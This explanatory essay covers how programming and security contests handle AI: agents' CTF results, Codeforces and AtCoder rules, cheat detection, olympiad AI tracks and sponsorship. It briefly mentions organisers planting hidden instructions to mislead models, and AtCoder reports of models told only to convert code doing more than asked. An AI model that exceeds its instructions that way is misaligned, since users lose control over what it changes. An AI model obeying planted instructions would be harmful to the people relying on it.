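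According to the essay, a team's place on the scoreboard now depends on how well it runs its agents and how much it can spend on them, sometimes more than on its security skill. Beginners lose the most, because they used to see themselves climb the rankings as they improved. Organisers tried to mislead the models with hidden instructions, or with technologies too new to be in the training data. Newer models detect the instructions and look up the technologies, and harder tricks make the challenges unpleasant for people.

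Some of this is one player's impression of a scene they loved, but other evidence points the same way. *24 Hours, 40 Challenges* (Orange and Wu, 2026) describes a group of three agents left to work on their own for 24 hours at BearcatCTF 2026. The agents solved 40 of 44 challenges and came 20th out of 362 teams.

Hack The Box, a company that runs security contests and training, is more optimistic about people. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (2026) reports that 17 of the top 25 teams at the company's 2026 benchmark contest had registered agent accounts. Across all teams, agent accounts made up 2.7% of accounts and earned 4.6% of the points. Those shares are small, but they can't include help from a model that a person used through an ordinary account. Fifteen teams solved every challenge, compared with three in 2025. The organisers had also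 changed the set of challenges, so agents may not fully explain the increase.

In November 2025 Hack The Box gave the same 36 challenges to human-only teams and teams with AI. Teams with AI solved them at 3.2 times the rate of human-only teams overall, but at only 1.69 times the rate among the top 5% of teams. AI thus helped ordinary teams more than excellent ones, as early chess computers did. One human-only team solved all 36 challenges, while the best team with AI solved 32. This is the strongest result here for unaided people, but it is a year old, and the models that the essay's author credits with the biggest changes came out at about that time or later.

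### What such a contest measures

People who let agents write the code still make many decisions. *I Stopped Coding for 11 Weeks — and Still Placed 3rd on Kaggle* (darragh, 2026) describes how a team of two came third out of 3,000 in a contest to translate Akkadian cuneiform tablets on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions. Over the eleven weeks, darragh wrote no code but sent about 10,000 messages, roughly 140 a day, to agents that produced 267,000. darragh's work was checking quality, setting constraints and deciding what to try next.

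This kind of skill is real, but it is hard to separate from the machine's. The organisers of a 2026 contest for fast graphics-chip code tried to separate them by having one category for agents working alone and another for people assisted by agents. Kamahori, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026*, report winning a first prize in the agent-only category and a second prize in the assisted one. Agents wrote every line of both entries. The remaining difference is how much a person steered the agents, which judges can't see in the finished code. OpenAI had a similar problem in a machine-learning contest that allowed agents, and its *What Parameter Golf taught us* lists attribution among the new difficulties, along with reviewing and scoring the entries.

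AtCoder plans to divide its long heuristic contests by whether people may use AI at all. In July 2026 the company was considering the idea and surveying contestants, according to its *Planned Changes to the Generative AI Rules for AHC* (2026). By August, AtCoder's *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* (2026) had announced plans for a Human Only Division and a With AI Division whose rules will assume that everyone uses AI. AtCoder has to change its contest system first and has not set a date. Some ISUCON contestants would like the same choice. ikura-hamu, who misses the older contests in which people did the work, asked for both divisions but doubted that ISUCON could manage it.

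A With AI Division has to deal with unequal spending. AtCoder is concerned that a more expensive subscription buys a better model, longer reasoning and more attempts, and few contestants could match the $1,300 that Sakana AI spent to win one four-hour contest. The company is therefore considering its own AI service, once the technology is cheap enough. Every contestant would get the same fixed credit and could use no other AI. AtCoder would also consider this for short contests, which currently ban most generative AI. It expects writing a lot of code without AI to become unusual, and does not want to tighten the rules each time the models improve.

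A fixed credit limit would make deciding how to use credits part of the contest. Suppose a contestant has ten credits left and needs one key idea. An attempt with a strong model uses five credits, and an attempt with a weak one uses one. If the strong model succeeds 30% of the time and the weak one 8%, two strong attempts have a 51% chance of finding the idea, and ten weak ones have a 57% chance. On a harder problem, where the success rates are 10% and 1%, two strong attempts have a 19% chance and ten weak ones about 10%. The contestant has to judge how hard the problem is before choosing a model.

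At least one organiser already supplies the AI. At a cloud-operations contest run by Amazon's cloud division, 13 teams had about three and a half hours to complete their tasks and could use the company's coding assistant, Kiro, for free. Classmethod's *Winning the GameDay for AWS Top Engineers with Kiro* mentions that contestants could use a top model as much as they wanted. Contestants then have the same access to AI regardless of what they can afford, but the organiser's costs rise as the contest gets longer or larger. AtCoder's heuristic contests attract hundreds of people and can run for two weeks, so their organiser would probably have to cap usage.

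AtCoder would also have to stop contestants from secretly using a better AI elsewhere, which is as hard as enforcing a ban. And the limit would apply only during the contest, so a contestant could still spend months and a lot of money beforehand working out the best prompts and methods for the official AI, as kawasy did for ISUCON.

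## How do online contests keep machines out, and does it work?

Most programming contests take place online, with entrants at home, and most organisers forbid help from AI. Codeforces and AtCoder have published detailed rules on what a contestant may ask a model to do. Such rules are hard to enforce because organisers see little more than the submitted programs and their submission times.

### What Codeforces forbids

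Codeforces announced its rule on 14 September 2024, two days after OpenAI released the first of its o1 models. The Decoder linked the decision to OpenAI's strong results in simulated Codeforces contests.

*Rule Restricting the Use of AI* (2024), by the site's founder, MikeMirzayanov, applies to everyone in a rated round, including unofficial participants. Contestants may not give an AI system the problem statement, a summary, an excerpt or a sub-problem to get code or a description of the solution. They also may not ask it why the judge rejected their program or, more generally, let it replace their own reasoning.

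Codeforces still allows three uses of AI during a round. Contestants may have an AI system translate the problem statement, but not summarise or interpret it. They may use completion tools such as GitHub Copilot for syntax and small suggestions, and they may have a model write simple routine code, such as the part that reads the input. Outside contests, people may use AI as they like. The wording of these rules was unchanged in spring 2026.

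Contestants soon found that the ban on entering "a sub-problem" left it unclear whether they could ask a model for the code of a standard algorithm. Many keep files of such code and paste from them during a round, which the rules allow, and one commenter asked how getting the same algorithm from a model was any different. In the string-flipping problem, for instance, the contestant has to think of using a fast Fourier transform, but the code for the transform is standard.

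### AtCoder's longer route to a ban

AtCoder first changed the rules for its beginners' contests. In *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC Due to the Rise of Generative AI* (2024), published that June, the company said some users were solving problems with AI, which had made ratings slightly less reliable. It did not want a complete ban, because AI had become hard to separate from ordinary programming tools.

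In November 2024, AtCoder tightened its rules on AI and applied them to its intermediate series, the Regular Contests. *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC and ARC Due to Technological Advancement* (2024) let contestants generate code with a model only as completion, to speed up typing. The hardest series, the Grand Contests, stayed exempt because AtCoder planned to set only problems there that AI could not solve. For a time, AtCoder also allowed AI in the upper division of the Regular Contests, according to its *Announcement Regarding ARC's Division System*.

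The exemption for Grand Contests ended after Grand Contest 073 on 28 September 2025, in which an AI solved problem C, worth 1,400 of the 4,800 points available across four problems. AtCoder (2025) apologised to the contestants and explained that it had allowed AI because it assumed AI alone could not solve any of the problems. Five days later it extended the ban to the Grand Contests.

AtCoder's October 2025 rules are stricter than those of Codeforces. Contestants may use a chatbot only to translate the problem statement, and only with a prompt from AtCoder that tells the model to output just the translation. They may not ask a model to explain a compiler error or to convert their own Python program into C++, and they must switch off AI code completion. AtCoder's *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC, ARC and AGC Due to Technological Advancement* (2025) gives practical reasons for the last two bans.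 Code completion may suggest a clever idea that the contestant never asked for, and users had reported that models told only to convert a program did more than that.

AtCoder (2025) still allows web search, but contestants may not use a search engine's AI mode or deliberately read the AI summary above the results. It is not a violation if a summary simply appears on the screen. The rules also allow code that a model wrote before the contest began, which answers the question the Codeforces commenter raised. For example, a contestant may use an AI-written Fourier transform saved beforehand, but may not ask a model for one after the start.

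### Heuristic contests and the Human Only Division

AtCoder originally welcomed AI in heuristic contests as an aid to creativity. *Introduction of Generative AI Rules in AHC* restricted only the use of a model to generate many programs automatically and select the best by score. AtCoder (2025) feared this would make the contest "pay-to-win".

The distinction stopped working within about a year. Ordinary chat services began writing programs, running them on test cases and improving them in a loop, sometimes in response to a standard prompt, as AtCoder confirmed in July 2026. A contestant could therefore break the rule against automated loops without knowing it. AtCoder at first planned to allow such services in its long heuristic contests, because users can't easily tell what the services do internally.

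AtCoder is stricter about short contests, where it has banned generative AI since 29 August 2026, with a few exceptions. Contestants may use set prompts to translate the problem statement and to convert the tools that AtCoder supplies into another programming language. They may also use the completion features of GitHub Copilot, Cursor and JetBrains AI Assistant.

AtCoder's main reason was that a model given only the statement could supply the ideas, the code and the improvements, which left little for the contestant to do. It still allowed code completion because heuristic solutions need much more code than algorithm solutions, and because completion tools respond immediately, without a chatbot's long reasoning. In algorithm contests, AtCoder worries that a contestant could describe the solution in a comment and have the tool turn it into code.

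| | Codeforces rounds | AtCoder algorithm contests | AtCoder short heuristic contests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the rules | September 2024 | October 2025 | August 2026 |
| Translating the statement | Direct translation only | With a set prompt or a translation tool | With a set prompt |
| AI code completion | Syntax and small suggestions | Forbidden | Three named products |
| Converting code to another language | Not mentioned | Forbidden | Only AtCoder's own tools |
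| Finding bugs | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Ideas and algorithms | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

AtCoder plans to split its long heuristic contests into a Human Only Division and a With AI Division, but has not set a starting date. Its survey of contestants, *長期AHCの参加部門に関するアンケート* (2026), closed on 17 August and includes draft rules. Both divisions would work on the same problem and share one table, with a mark beside each name, but each would have its own ratings. People in the Human Only Division could still use AI for their job or studies during the contest.

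That division will probably be the hardest to police, because a programmer who uses an AI agent at work all day would have to avoid using it on the contest problem every evening for up to two weeks.

### What organisers can detect

#### Matching code

Codeforces treats two matching programs as evidence of cheating if the shared code was not public before the round. Similarity checkers usually ignore names and spacing, cut each program into short overlapping runs of symbols, and count how many runs two programs share. A long shared stretch suggests that both contestants got the code from the same place.

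Comparing submissions for shared runs of code works well against people who pass a solution around but badly against AI, because a model can write a new program for each user. Two AI-written programs may solve the string-flipping problem with the same Fourier idea and still share few runs, as two honest programs may. A coordinator of beginners' rounds told Pan and colleagues about users who had relied on AI in thirty contests without a single automatic flag.

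Some cheating leaves no machine-written code to find. A commenter under Um_nik's post described a contestant who asks a model for the idea behind one problem and then writes the program unaided. The code matches the contestant's usual style. If the problem's rating equals the contestant's own, they would have had an even chance of solving it honestly, so their success isn't surprising.

Statistics can catch such a person only slowly. Suppose the contestant gets help with one problem like this in every round and always solves it. After n rounds the expected number of honest solutions is n/2, with a standard deviation of √n/2, and the actual number is n. The z-score is therefore

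(n − n/2) / (√n/2) = √n

It takes 19 rounds to pass a z-score of 4.25, the level at which FIDE presumes cheating in online chess, and many contestants don't enter that many rounds in a year. The contestant's rating also rises over those rounds, so each further solution is less surprising. In chess, by contrast, a player makes dozens of moves in one game, and officials can check every one.

#### Jumps and odd patterns

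Organisers also look for sudden improvement, but honest people improve suddenly too. One Codeforces user practised for months on US olympiad problems before entering rounds regularly, then gained about 200 points in several contests in a row. New accounts are even harder to judge because newcomer bonuses push up their displayed ratings.

Another warning sign is an account that solves the hardest problem and skips easier ones. But some honest contestants skipped easier problems to try problem G in Codeforces Global Round 29, and any who solved it would have shown the same pattern.

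#### Timing

Pan and colleagues searched the logs of 336 rated Codeforces rounds from 2022 to 2025 for contestants who solved problems at unnaturally regular intervals. For each contestant with at least three accepted solutions, they divided the standard deviation of the gaps between solutions by the average gap. Gaps of 10, 11 and 9 minutes give a ratio of about 0.08, and gaps of 4, 12 and 35 minutes give about 0.77. After September 2024, the number of contestants with ratios below 0.2 rose sharply in several kinds of round, and tens of thousands of results were below 0.05.

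The second figure is weaker evidence of cheating than it seems. Someone with three accepted solutions has only two gaps between them, and gaps of 20 and 21 minutes are enough to fall below 0.05. If gaps vary the way random waiting times do, 3% to 5% of honest contestants with two gaps would fall below 0.05 by chance. The logs cover 4.8 million entries, so chance alone could produce tens of thousands of such cases. The rise over time is better evidence, though it could partly reflect more people solving exactly three problems. Pan and colleagues say these patterns don't prove that any particular person cheated.

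#### Reports from other contestants

People often catch cheating that software misses. Volunteers run a browser extension and a public database where users report suspicious accounts with evidence, and moderators review each report before adding a name. Community moderators have also planted faulty solutions in Telegram groups that trade answers during rounds. When hundreds of submissions failed the same rare test case, the moderators knew the code had come from those groups.

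Deterrence is weak because new accounts are free. A steward of the Chinese site Luogu told Pan and colleagues that the staff could catch 200 AI users in one evening, but "next week they come back with new accounts".

#### How many get caught

In these logs, Codeforces removed 2% to 3% of entrants from the average Div. 3 or Div. 4 round, about 1.8% from Div. 2 and 0.18% from Div. 1. The rates did not jump after the 2024 rule, and they fell slightly in Div. 2 and Div. 3. If models had made cheating much more common and Codeforces had kept catching the same share of cheats, the rates should have risen. The share of accepted solutions written in Python also rose markedly, which is consistent with wider use of AI, since models tend to write Python by default. These figures suggest that Codeforces has been missing a growing share of cheats, but they aren't enough to estimate that share.

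Single rounds can look much worse than the average. ink65536 (2026) reported moving from 3141st to 3017th place in *Goodbye 2025* after Codeforces removed cheats from the round, which means that about 4% of the people ahead of them (124 of 3,140) were removed. ink65536 blames AI for all of these cases, but Codeforces also removes people for sharing code.

### What a false accusation costs

Platforms punish cheating with anything from a warning to a permanent ban, and some publish the cheaters' names. A contestant who hopes a good rating will lead to a job may therefore lose much more than one result.

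Even a check that is rarely wrong can accuse many innocent people if it tests enough entries. The Codeforces logs contain about 1.2 million entries a year. If a check wrongly flagged one honest entry in a thousand, it would lead to about 1,200 false accusations a year. At one in ten thousand, there would be about 120.

Pan and colleagues report that Luogu's error rate is well below one in ten thousand, because its staff reversed only a handful out of thousands of penalties. But this counts only mistakes that the staff later acknowledged. Few people appeal, and appeals in AI cases rarely succeed. One contestant in the study, who had earlier condemned AI cheating, was put on a volunteer-run list of AI cheaters. The contestant denied using a model and said the ideas had come from classmates in the same computer lab, but opened a new account instead of appealing. The contestant may therefore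 have cheated without using AI, and the reversal statistics would not count that error.

Volunteers' early automatic detectors wrongly flagged so many people that the volunteers switched to checking mostly by hand. "You can't have a tool that outs people and still be wrong," one of them told Pan and colleagues. Even then, they had to withdraw a group of accusations based on a single programming habit that appears in both models' code and some people's.

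Users can also accuse each other on weak evidence. In one Codeforces thread, a user called another a cheat because the site had marked some of that person's programs as "skipped". The site does this to cheats' programs, but it also skips an accepted program whenever its author submits a newer one that passes.

After Global Round 29, Codeforces removed many of the people who had solved problem G. One commenter complained that the site seemed to have removed every low-rated contestant with a correct answer, and another replied that no such contestant could have solved the problem. Um_nik, who did not take part in the clean-up, thought some of the methods were "very questionable" and that there might have been several false positives.

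Cheats also harm honest contestants, though the harm to each person in the middle of a large set of standings is small. By the formula Codeforces published in 2015, the 124 places that ink65536 regained make a difference of only a few rating points. The harm is far larger near the top, where falling from fifth to tenth means about 30 fewer points. This may be why the most highly rated contestants complained loudest about that round.

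### Organisers who stopped ranking

Some organisers have withheld rankings they could not trust. Students take the Canadian Computing Competition at school, supervised by teachers, but on computers connected to an online judge. In 2025 the organisers, at the University of Waterloo, withheld the official results because many students had submitted code they had not written themselves, and the organisers believed no ranking could be fair or accurate. Students who had worked honestly also received no official result.

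Advent of Code, a popular series of programming puzzles each December, removed its global leaderboard in 2025 after ten years. The board listed the first hundred people to solve each puzzle, and by 2024 some entries appeared within seconds, too soon for a person to have read the text. Eric Wastl, who created the series, had asked people not to use AI models until each day's board was full. The reasons he gave for removing the board were broader than AI, which people often cite as the cause. He said the board caused stress for him and many users, and that some people had attacked the site to get ahead. Friends can still compare times on private leaderboards.

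Security contests also have to decide whether to allow AI. LakeCTF's *The no-LLM policy* bans every form of generative AI, including autocomplete, partly because its organisers worried that challenge writers were losing their motivation. The Atari Homebrew Awards, for new games written for old consoles, shut down after eight years. The stated reason, quoted in *AI kills another coding competition* (Chalk, 2026), was a lack of interest "in giving awards to the output of large language models".

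### Stricter checks or trust?

In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 89% of contestants regarded using AI in an official contest as essentially cheating, and 88% were willing to follow whatever rules the organisers set. Both figures are probably too high, because people who cheat have a reason to lie. Only 61% trusted organisers to enforce the rules fairly.

People disagree about what to do. In *AI has ruined this contest, especially for Div. 1 contestants*, SirOcylder (2025) wanted Codeforces to respond to Global Round 29 by requiring contestants who solve late problems to write a short justification of their solutions, controlling accounts and devices more strictly, and penalising cheats more heavily. Codeforces did recalculate the ratings, but SirOcylder recorded this only on 15 October, 25 days after the round.

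Requiring a written justification would probably not stop anyone for long, since a model can write that too. Identity checks are more promising because they would make it harder to return after a ban. But they would require Codeforces to collect personal data from people all over the world, many of them children, and they would not stop people from cheating under their own names.

Sunb1m proposed that Codeforces quietly move likely cheats into a separate pool instead of banning them publicly. Trusted users would report suspects, and those moved would see normal-looking standings but affect nobody else's rating. They would learn nothing about how they had been caught. Commenters objected that anyone could check the real standings from a second account, and that a secret penalty would not deter people who cheat to impress employers. More seriously, an honest contestant placed in the pool by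 mistake would not know, and so could not appeal.

Another idea from the interviews by Pan and colleagues is for the platform to supply the editor or a locked-down browser. A steward replied that this would be expensive to maintain worldwide, start an arms race with cheaters, and most hurt people with slow computers or connections. A locked-down browser also can't detect a phone on the desk.

The other is an audit lottery, in which the organisers pick some accepted solutions at random after each round and question the people who wrote them. Interviewing 1% of the entrants in a round of 15,000 for ten minutes each would take 25 hours. Someone who cheated in 50 rounds would have about a 40% chance of being picked at least once. That would deter cheating if the penalty were severe, but it needs staff that a free site may not have. The interviewers would also have to tell a cheat from an honest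 teenager who is nervous and speaking a second language.

People who favor relying on trust argue that online rules can't be fully enforced. When a contestant pointed out that AI-written programs might all differ, Mirzayanov answered that Codeforces also can't tell whether a person is working alone or with a large team. He hoped that most people would keep following the rules without looking for loopholes. AtCoder also relies on its contestants' integrity, but warns that it may take legal action if many users clearly break the rules. Um_nik is willing to accept some cheating because online contests have never been able to keep every cheater out.

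One contestant called this a prisoners' dilemma, since everyone is better off if all follow the rules but each person gains by cheating. This applies only to people who mainly want the rating. Someone who competes to find out what they can solve gains nothing from a borrowed answer, and several commenters gave that as their reason for carrying on.

Pan and colleagues suggest comparing contestants' online ratings with their results at supervised events. Experienced setters and coaches would review anyone whose online rating jumped by more than 500 points while their in-person results were consistently poor. Chess officials can also watch how a player does under supervision. The comparison would be most useful for students, who have in-person contests to enter. Many Codeforces users have never taken part in a supervised contest, so there would be no results to compare with their ratings.

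## How do the olympiads and championship finals treat AI?

Contestants at the olympiads and championship finals cannot consult AI, because they sit in a hall and use the organisers' computers. The organisers therefore do not have to judge from a finished program whether a machine helped write it, as organisers of online rounds do. Their difficulties are choosing who gets a place in the hall and deciding what to offer AI companies that want to compete at the same time.

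### Inside the hall

The IOI's 2026 contest rules don't mention AI, but they ban all outside contact, which covers language models as well as human helpers. Contestants use an assigned computer that may connect only to the contest system, and even one "ping", a command that checks whether another machine responds, can lead to disqualification. They may not bring phones, watches, earphones, bags or printed material. Contestants who want to use their own keyboards must submit them for inspection during the practice session, and the keyboards can't have a wireless connection or keep settings after being unplugged. With these rules, the IOI doesn't need the detailed lists of permitted AI uses that Codeforces and AtCoder publish.

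The main safeguards were already in place in 2025. That year, contestants also had to leave phones and backpacks outside on contest days and could submit items late only in an emergency. The 2026 rules require staff at the entrance to refuse any keyboard or mouse offered at the last minute, because they can't inspect it properly there.

The ICPC finals work in much the same way. ICPC's *Schedule of Events* (2026), a July draft for the now-postponed finals, bans electronic devices from the team area. Regional contests often copy these conditions. For example, Ateneo's *Contest Rules*, for a site in the Philippines, require every team to use identical machines.

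Unlike IOI contestants, ICPC teams may bring some code on paper. The 2025 contest for Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg (BAPC) let each team bring three copies of a printed reference document. The ICPC Europe Championship's *Official Rules* allow code written beforehand only if it comes from such a document. A team could type in a printed Fourier transform for the string-flipping problem, whereas an IOI contestant would have to know it by heart. An AI model could have written the printed code, but without seeing the contest problem.

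The IOI's tasks are most exposed to leaks the evening before each contest day, when leaders from every country see and translate them. Leaders and contestants may not communicate from then until the contest ends, and the IOI may disqualify a whole team if its leader breaks this rule. In 2025 the technical committee also told leaders not to translate with online AI tools, according to the IOI's *Minutes of the Meetings 27 July 2025* (2025). It gave them a machine-translation system with privacy guarantees instead. A leader who pasted a task into a public chatbot hours before the contest would have sent it to an outside company that might have been about to compete on the same task.

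### Getting into the hall

Countries and universities choose their contestants before the final, often with less supervision than at the final. The ICPC rules for the 2023–24 regional contests require faculty supervision at any contest that promotes teams to a higher level. An online round can count only if faculty watch the teams, and its reliability depends on how carefully each university supervises its own students.

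Canadian students took the Repêchage, a qualifying test for the country's mathematics olympiad, at home without supervision. It was a possible route to Canada's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). According to Beckett Bradford's essay for Proofs and Prompts, the score needed to advance rose to a perfect mark for the first time, and the organisers discontinued the test because they were worried about cheating. A perfect cutoff doesn't prove that anyone cheated, since the paper may have been easy, but it meant that an honest student who lost a single mark did not advance and that the test could no longer separate the top students.

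The Canadian Computing Competition, which withheld its 2025 results, is also a route to international teams. Its top students go on to the Canadian Computing Olympiad, held in person. Look (2025), in *University of Waterloo withholds prestigious coding competition results over suspected AI cheating*, quotes a contestant who remembered one teacher watching eight students, with no strict barrier to opening websites. Another former contestant said students can now cheat without leaving their editor, because GitHub Copilot works inside it. J.P. Pretti, one of the two co-chairs who announced the decision to withhold the results, is also the IOI's secretary.

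A few cheats do far more damage in a qualifying test than in a weekly round. Suppose 1,000 students compete for 30 places, and 20 of them submit a model's nearly perfect solutions. Those 2% of entrants take two thirds of the places. A supervised second round will expose most of them, because they can't repeat their results, but the 20 honest students they displaced won't have been invited. The organisers could make room for those students by inviting 50 people instead of 30, but a larger in-person event costs more.

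Canada kept both its school round and its olympiad. The organisers, who had promised better technology and supervision, published rankings again in CEMC's *Results Booklet* (2026). The olympiad took place at the University of Waterloo in May, and CEMC's *2026 Canadian Computing Olympiad Summary* (2026) lists all four members of the IOI team among the gold medallists. Students who had cheated in the school round would have had little chance of making that team.

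### How AI companies entered the 2025 IOI

An AI track is a separate category in which AI systems attempt the contest's problems. Someone has to decide which systems to admit, check how they run, and control when the results come out. In 2025 the IOI settled most of these points during the event.

The plan grew out of sponsorship talks involving IOI president Sun Teck Tan, the treasurer, and Luca Versari of the technical committee. The International Committee, which manages the IOI between events, had not approved it. According to the committee's minutes in IOI (2025), members discussed it when they met in Bolivia in late July. By then the IOI had invited companies but signed no agreements, and it had a protocol only for the one company competing on site. Tan told the committee that two more would take part remotely, starting an hour after the contestants. He later told the General Assembly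 that there were four.

The committee then drafted conditions:

- IOI staff would check the on-site system, which had no internet access. Online entries relied on the honour system, and those companies had to state that nobody had verified or supervised their runs for human help.
- Companies needed the IOI's approval to publish a result, and had to wait until a week after the closing ceremony.
- No company could mention another AI company in its announcement.
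- The IOI asked every company to describe all human involvement in its run.

OpenAI's gold-level score at the 2025 IOI came from the online category. The contest system could confirm the score, but the IOI had to rely on OpenAI's statement that no person had helped.

Benjamin Burton, the IOI's previous president, warned the committee about the "immense backlash" the IMO had faced over AI companies. He hoped that AI would not "chew up the headlines". A week's delay gives the medallists some time before companies announce their results, but those announcements can still get more attention than the medals.

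Delegation leaders were angry that they had heard so late. According to IOI's *General Assembly*, the General Assembly, made up mostly of these leaders, "owns" the IOI in a sense, but it meets only during the event, so nobody could have consulted it in the spring. Tan apologised for the lack of communication, and in a straw poll a solid majority were "mostly okay" with going ahead the next day. New Zealand later cited the secrecy in a motion to remove Tan as president, though most of its complaints had nothing to do with AI. The motion failed because the vote, 39 to 34 in favour, fell short of the required two thirds.

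Despite the anger, the leaders voted 32 to 1 for an AI competition after a long group discussion, with strong support for allowing only on-site entries. The scientific committee agreed, and wanted companies to bring their own hardware and the IOI to enforce the limits, so that nobody could help a system or leak a task. It also warned that an AI track would mean extra work and should go ahead only if the IOI gained a great deal from it.

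By February 2026, the IOI had not decided whether to hold an AI contest. At the International Committee's meeting that month, Tan said he intended to hold one in August, and Pretti pointed out that the committee had not agreed to it. The members formed a working group, and one of them asked for a clear plan by June (IOI's *Minutes of 9 February to 13 February Meetings* (2026)). They also discussed changing the regulations to let the General Assembly vote electronically on urgent questions between events.

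Nvidia's run at the 2026 IOI was unsupervised, not the on-site entry the leaders had wanted, although Ficek and colleagues thank the IOI for its time and support. The judge's scores are still good evidence of what the submitted programs could do. The claim that the system kept to the contestants' time limit and had no internet access or human help rests on Nvidia's account.

### A track with published rules

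The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI), a newer contest in which school students build machine-learning models, published its conditions for AI systems before its event in Astana in August 2026. Each organisation could enter up to three systems, of which at most one could be unavailable to the public. The systems had two six-hour sessions with three problems each, in parallel with the students' rounds, and up to 50 submissions per problem. Companies ran them remotely on their own hardware, with no limit on computing power. The submitted solutions ran on identical machines, so a company could use more computing power to find a solution but not to run it.

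The FAQ on IOAI's *AI Model Track* strictly limits human involvement. A person may start the system with a short prompt written by the IOAI and enter another standard prompt if it stops. They may restart a failed service but can't correct the system's work. Companies must also report their systems' running time, cost and number of tokens, which the IOI did not require in 2025. Within 30 minutes of each session's end, the system itself must submit a short technical report on each problem.

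The IOAI ranks AI systems separately from the students and publishes only percentiles, after scaling the scores on each task against the best AI score. If the best system earns 80 points on a task and another earns 60, the second gets 75% of the top mark, but the same 60 points could have counted as 100% if the best system had not entered. The result therefore shows how a system compares with the other AI entrants, not where it would have placed among the students. Only the IOAI may publish a comparison with people.

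Under the IOAI's rules, companies can't withdraw once they have taken part in a session, so poor scores stay in the table. This matters because a company is more likely to announce a good result than a bad one. Suppose five equally strong systems have an expected score of 60, with a standard deviation of 10 due to chance. The best of the five will score about 72 on average, so if only the winner publishes, readers will overestimate all five. The IOI's 2025 conditions restricted what companies could announce but did not oblige anyone to publish a poor score. The IOAI does let a company choose a pseudonym within 48 hours of seeing its percentiles, but this makes the company ineligible for a medal.

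Companies that want a medal must send the jury full records of the run, including every model input, output and tool use, which the jury keeps confidential. A company could edit its records before sending them, so this is weaker than watching the run. The IOAI partly makes up for this by giving medals only to publicly available models, which the jury can rerun. OpenAI's winning system at the 2025 ICPC finals relied on an experimental model for the hardest problem, so under the IOAI's rules it could have appeared in the ranking but not won a medal.

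| | Check on how the system ran | Who announces the score | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI 2025, on site | Staff present | The company, with IOI approval | At least a week after the closing ceremony |
| IOI 2025, online | Honour system | The company, with IOI approval | At least a week after the closing ceremony |
| ICPC finals 2025 | The ICPC reviewed Google's programs but not its system | The companies | 13 days after the contest |
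| IOAI 2026 | Jury examines records afterwards | The IOAI | After approval by the jury and board, up to about six weeks later |

Each company may also nominate a member of the track's jury, subject to the IOAI's approval. The IOAI's scientific committee and board make the binding decisions, but a juror nominated by one company could still help judge a competitor's system.

### AI companies as sponsors

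Some companies that want their systems ranked also help fund the contests. According to Tan, OpenAI was one of the IOI's three new sponsors in 2025, the year its system competed there. OpenAI is also a top-tier "Diamond" sponsor of the IMO Association, and gave a year of ChatGPT Pro to every gold medallist in 2026, according to IMO's *OpenAI to offer ChatGPT Pro for Gold medal and Mirzakhani award winners*. The IOAI lets each sponsor enter two AI systems free, while other organisations get one free entry and pay €25,000 for each additional one. Huawei, which develops AI models, sponsors a side contest at the ICPC finals.

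The case for accepting the money is mainly practical. The IOI had lost sponsors after 2024 and struggled to find countries willing to host, and Tan told the committee that the 2025 event might not have taken place without global sponsors. In February 2026 central sponsorship was about €300,000, roughly eleven times the €27,500 the IOI budgeted from other income that year. Wolfgang Pohl, who is organising the 2027 event, had pointed out that international sponsorship covers only a small part of what a host spends. Tan answered that even a small amount makes an enormous difference to some hosts. Sponsors can also leave at short notice, as two had recently done.

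Tan also hoped that an AI contest would pay for other projects, such as a training camp for coaches. Another argument for an official track is that it lets the organisers set conditions for companies, which will try the problems anyway once they are public. Committee members accepted that later attempts were inevitable, but told Tan that letting AI compete at the same time as the students was very different.

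The strongest objection in 2025 was to secrecy about payments from AI companies. Mexico and Canada asked how much the companies were paying to take part, and the organisers said they could not disclose it. The treasurer had told the committee that the amounts were substantial, but another member told the assembly he thought they were not enough. Without the figures, delegation leaders could not judge whether the money was worth the disruption.

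The IOI also has a conflict of interest, because it must decide whether to approve, correct or refuse the wording of an announcement by a company that helps fund it. The minutes give no sign that OpenAI got special treatment, and a rule that applies to every company makes favouritism harder. But the pressure to approve would be greatest in a year when other sponsors had left. Publishing the fees and leaving approval to people who don't negotiate sponsorship would reduce that pressure. In 2025 the IOI did not publish the fees, and its contact for approving announcements was Versari, who had taken part in the sponsorship talks.

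## What happens to a rating system when machines are stronger than every rated person?

An IOI medal depends on one event in a supervised hall, while a rating builds up over years from results against thousands of other people. Ratings compare only contestants in the same pool, meaning the group whose results go into one calculation. The effect of stronger machines on human ratings therefore depends on whether the machines enter that pool.

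### Engines on their own lists

Chess engines are rated separately from people, on lists that volunteers publish using results from games between engines. CCRL (2025), one of these volunteer testing groups, ranked Torch v4 first in its December list for Chess960, with a rating of 4090. Stockfish 17.1 had 4081, and each rating has a margin of error of 10 points, so their order could be due to chance. The list is based on 800,876 games among 558 programs.

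Rating differences are meaningful only within a single pool, and the people who run an engine list choose where its scale starts. Torch's 4090 and Carlsen's record of 2882 therefore don't show that Torch is about 1,200 points stronger. Even two engine lists can disagree. In the forum thread *which is more realistic in human terms, ccrl or cegt?*, a user estimated that CCRL rated most engines of strong amateur level 200 to 250 points higher than a rival list did, and attributed the gap to the different software used for the calculations.

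Computer Chess Index (2026) tries to connect its ratings to those on Lichess, a free chess site, by running its engines there as bots. One bot, running the engine Reckless, is rated 3517 on the index and has two Lichess ratings, 2741 and 2888. A much weaker bot is rated 1366 on the index and 1785 and 1614 on Lichess. Converting index ratings to Lichess ratings would mean subtracting more than 600 points for the first bot and adding more than 200 for the second, and the index warns that the scales are "not directly comparable".

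Matches between people and engines could connect their rating pools, but the gap is now too wide to measure well. A player rated 1,000 points below an opponent scores about one point in 317 games, so a grandmaster would have to play thousands of games to get a usable estimate of the gap.

Chess engines and human players are rated in separate pools, so improvements in engines did not lower grandmasters' ratings. AtCoder plans to split its long heuristic contests into divisions with and without AI, which would also have separate ratings.

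### What hidden machine users cost everyone else

Codeforces also bars machines from its pool, but a contestant who secretly uses a model brings one in under a human rating. Suppose ten accounts rated 1500 use a model that performs at 2600, in a round with an honest contestant rated 1900. By the Elo formula, a person rated 1500 has a 1 in 11 chance of finishing above one rated 1900, so on average about 0.9 of the ten accounts should finish above the honest contestant. With the model performing at 2600, each account's chance is 98%, so on average about 9.8 of them do. The honest contestant finishes about nine places lower than expected from the ratings, despite performing no worse.

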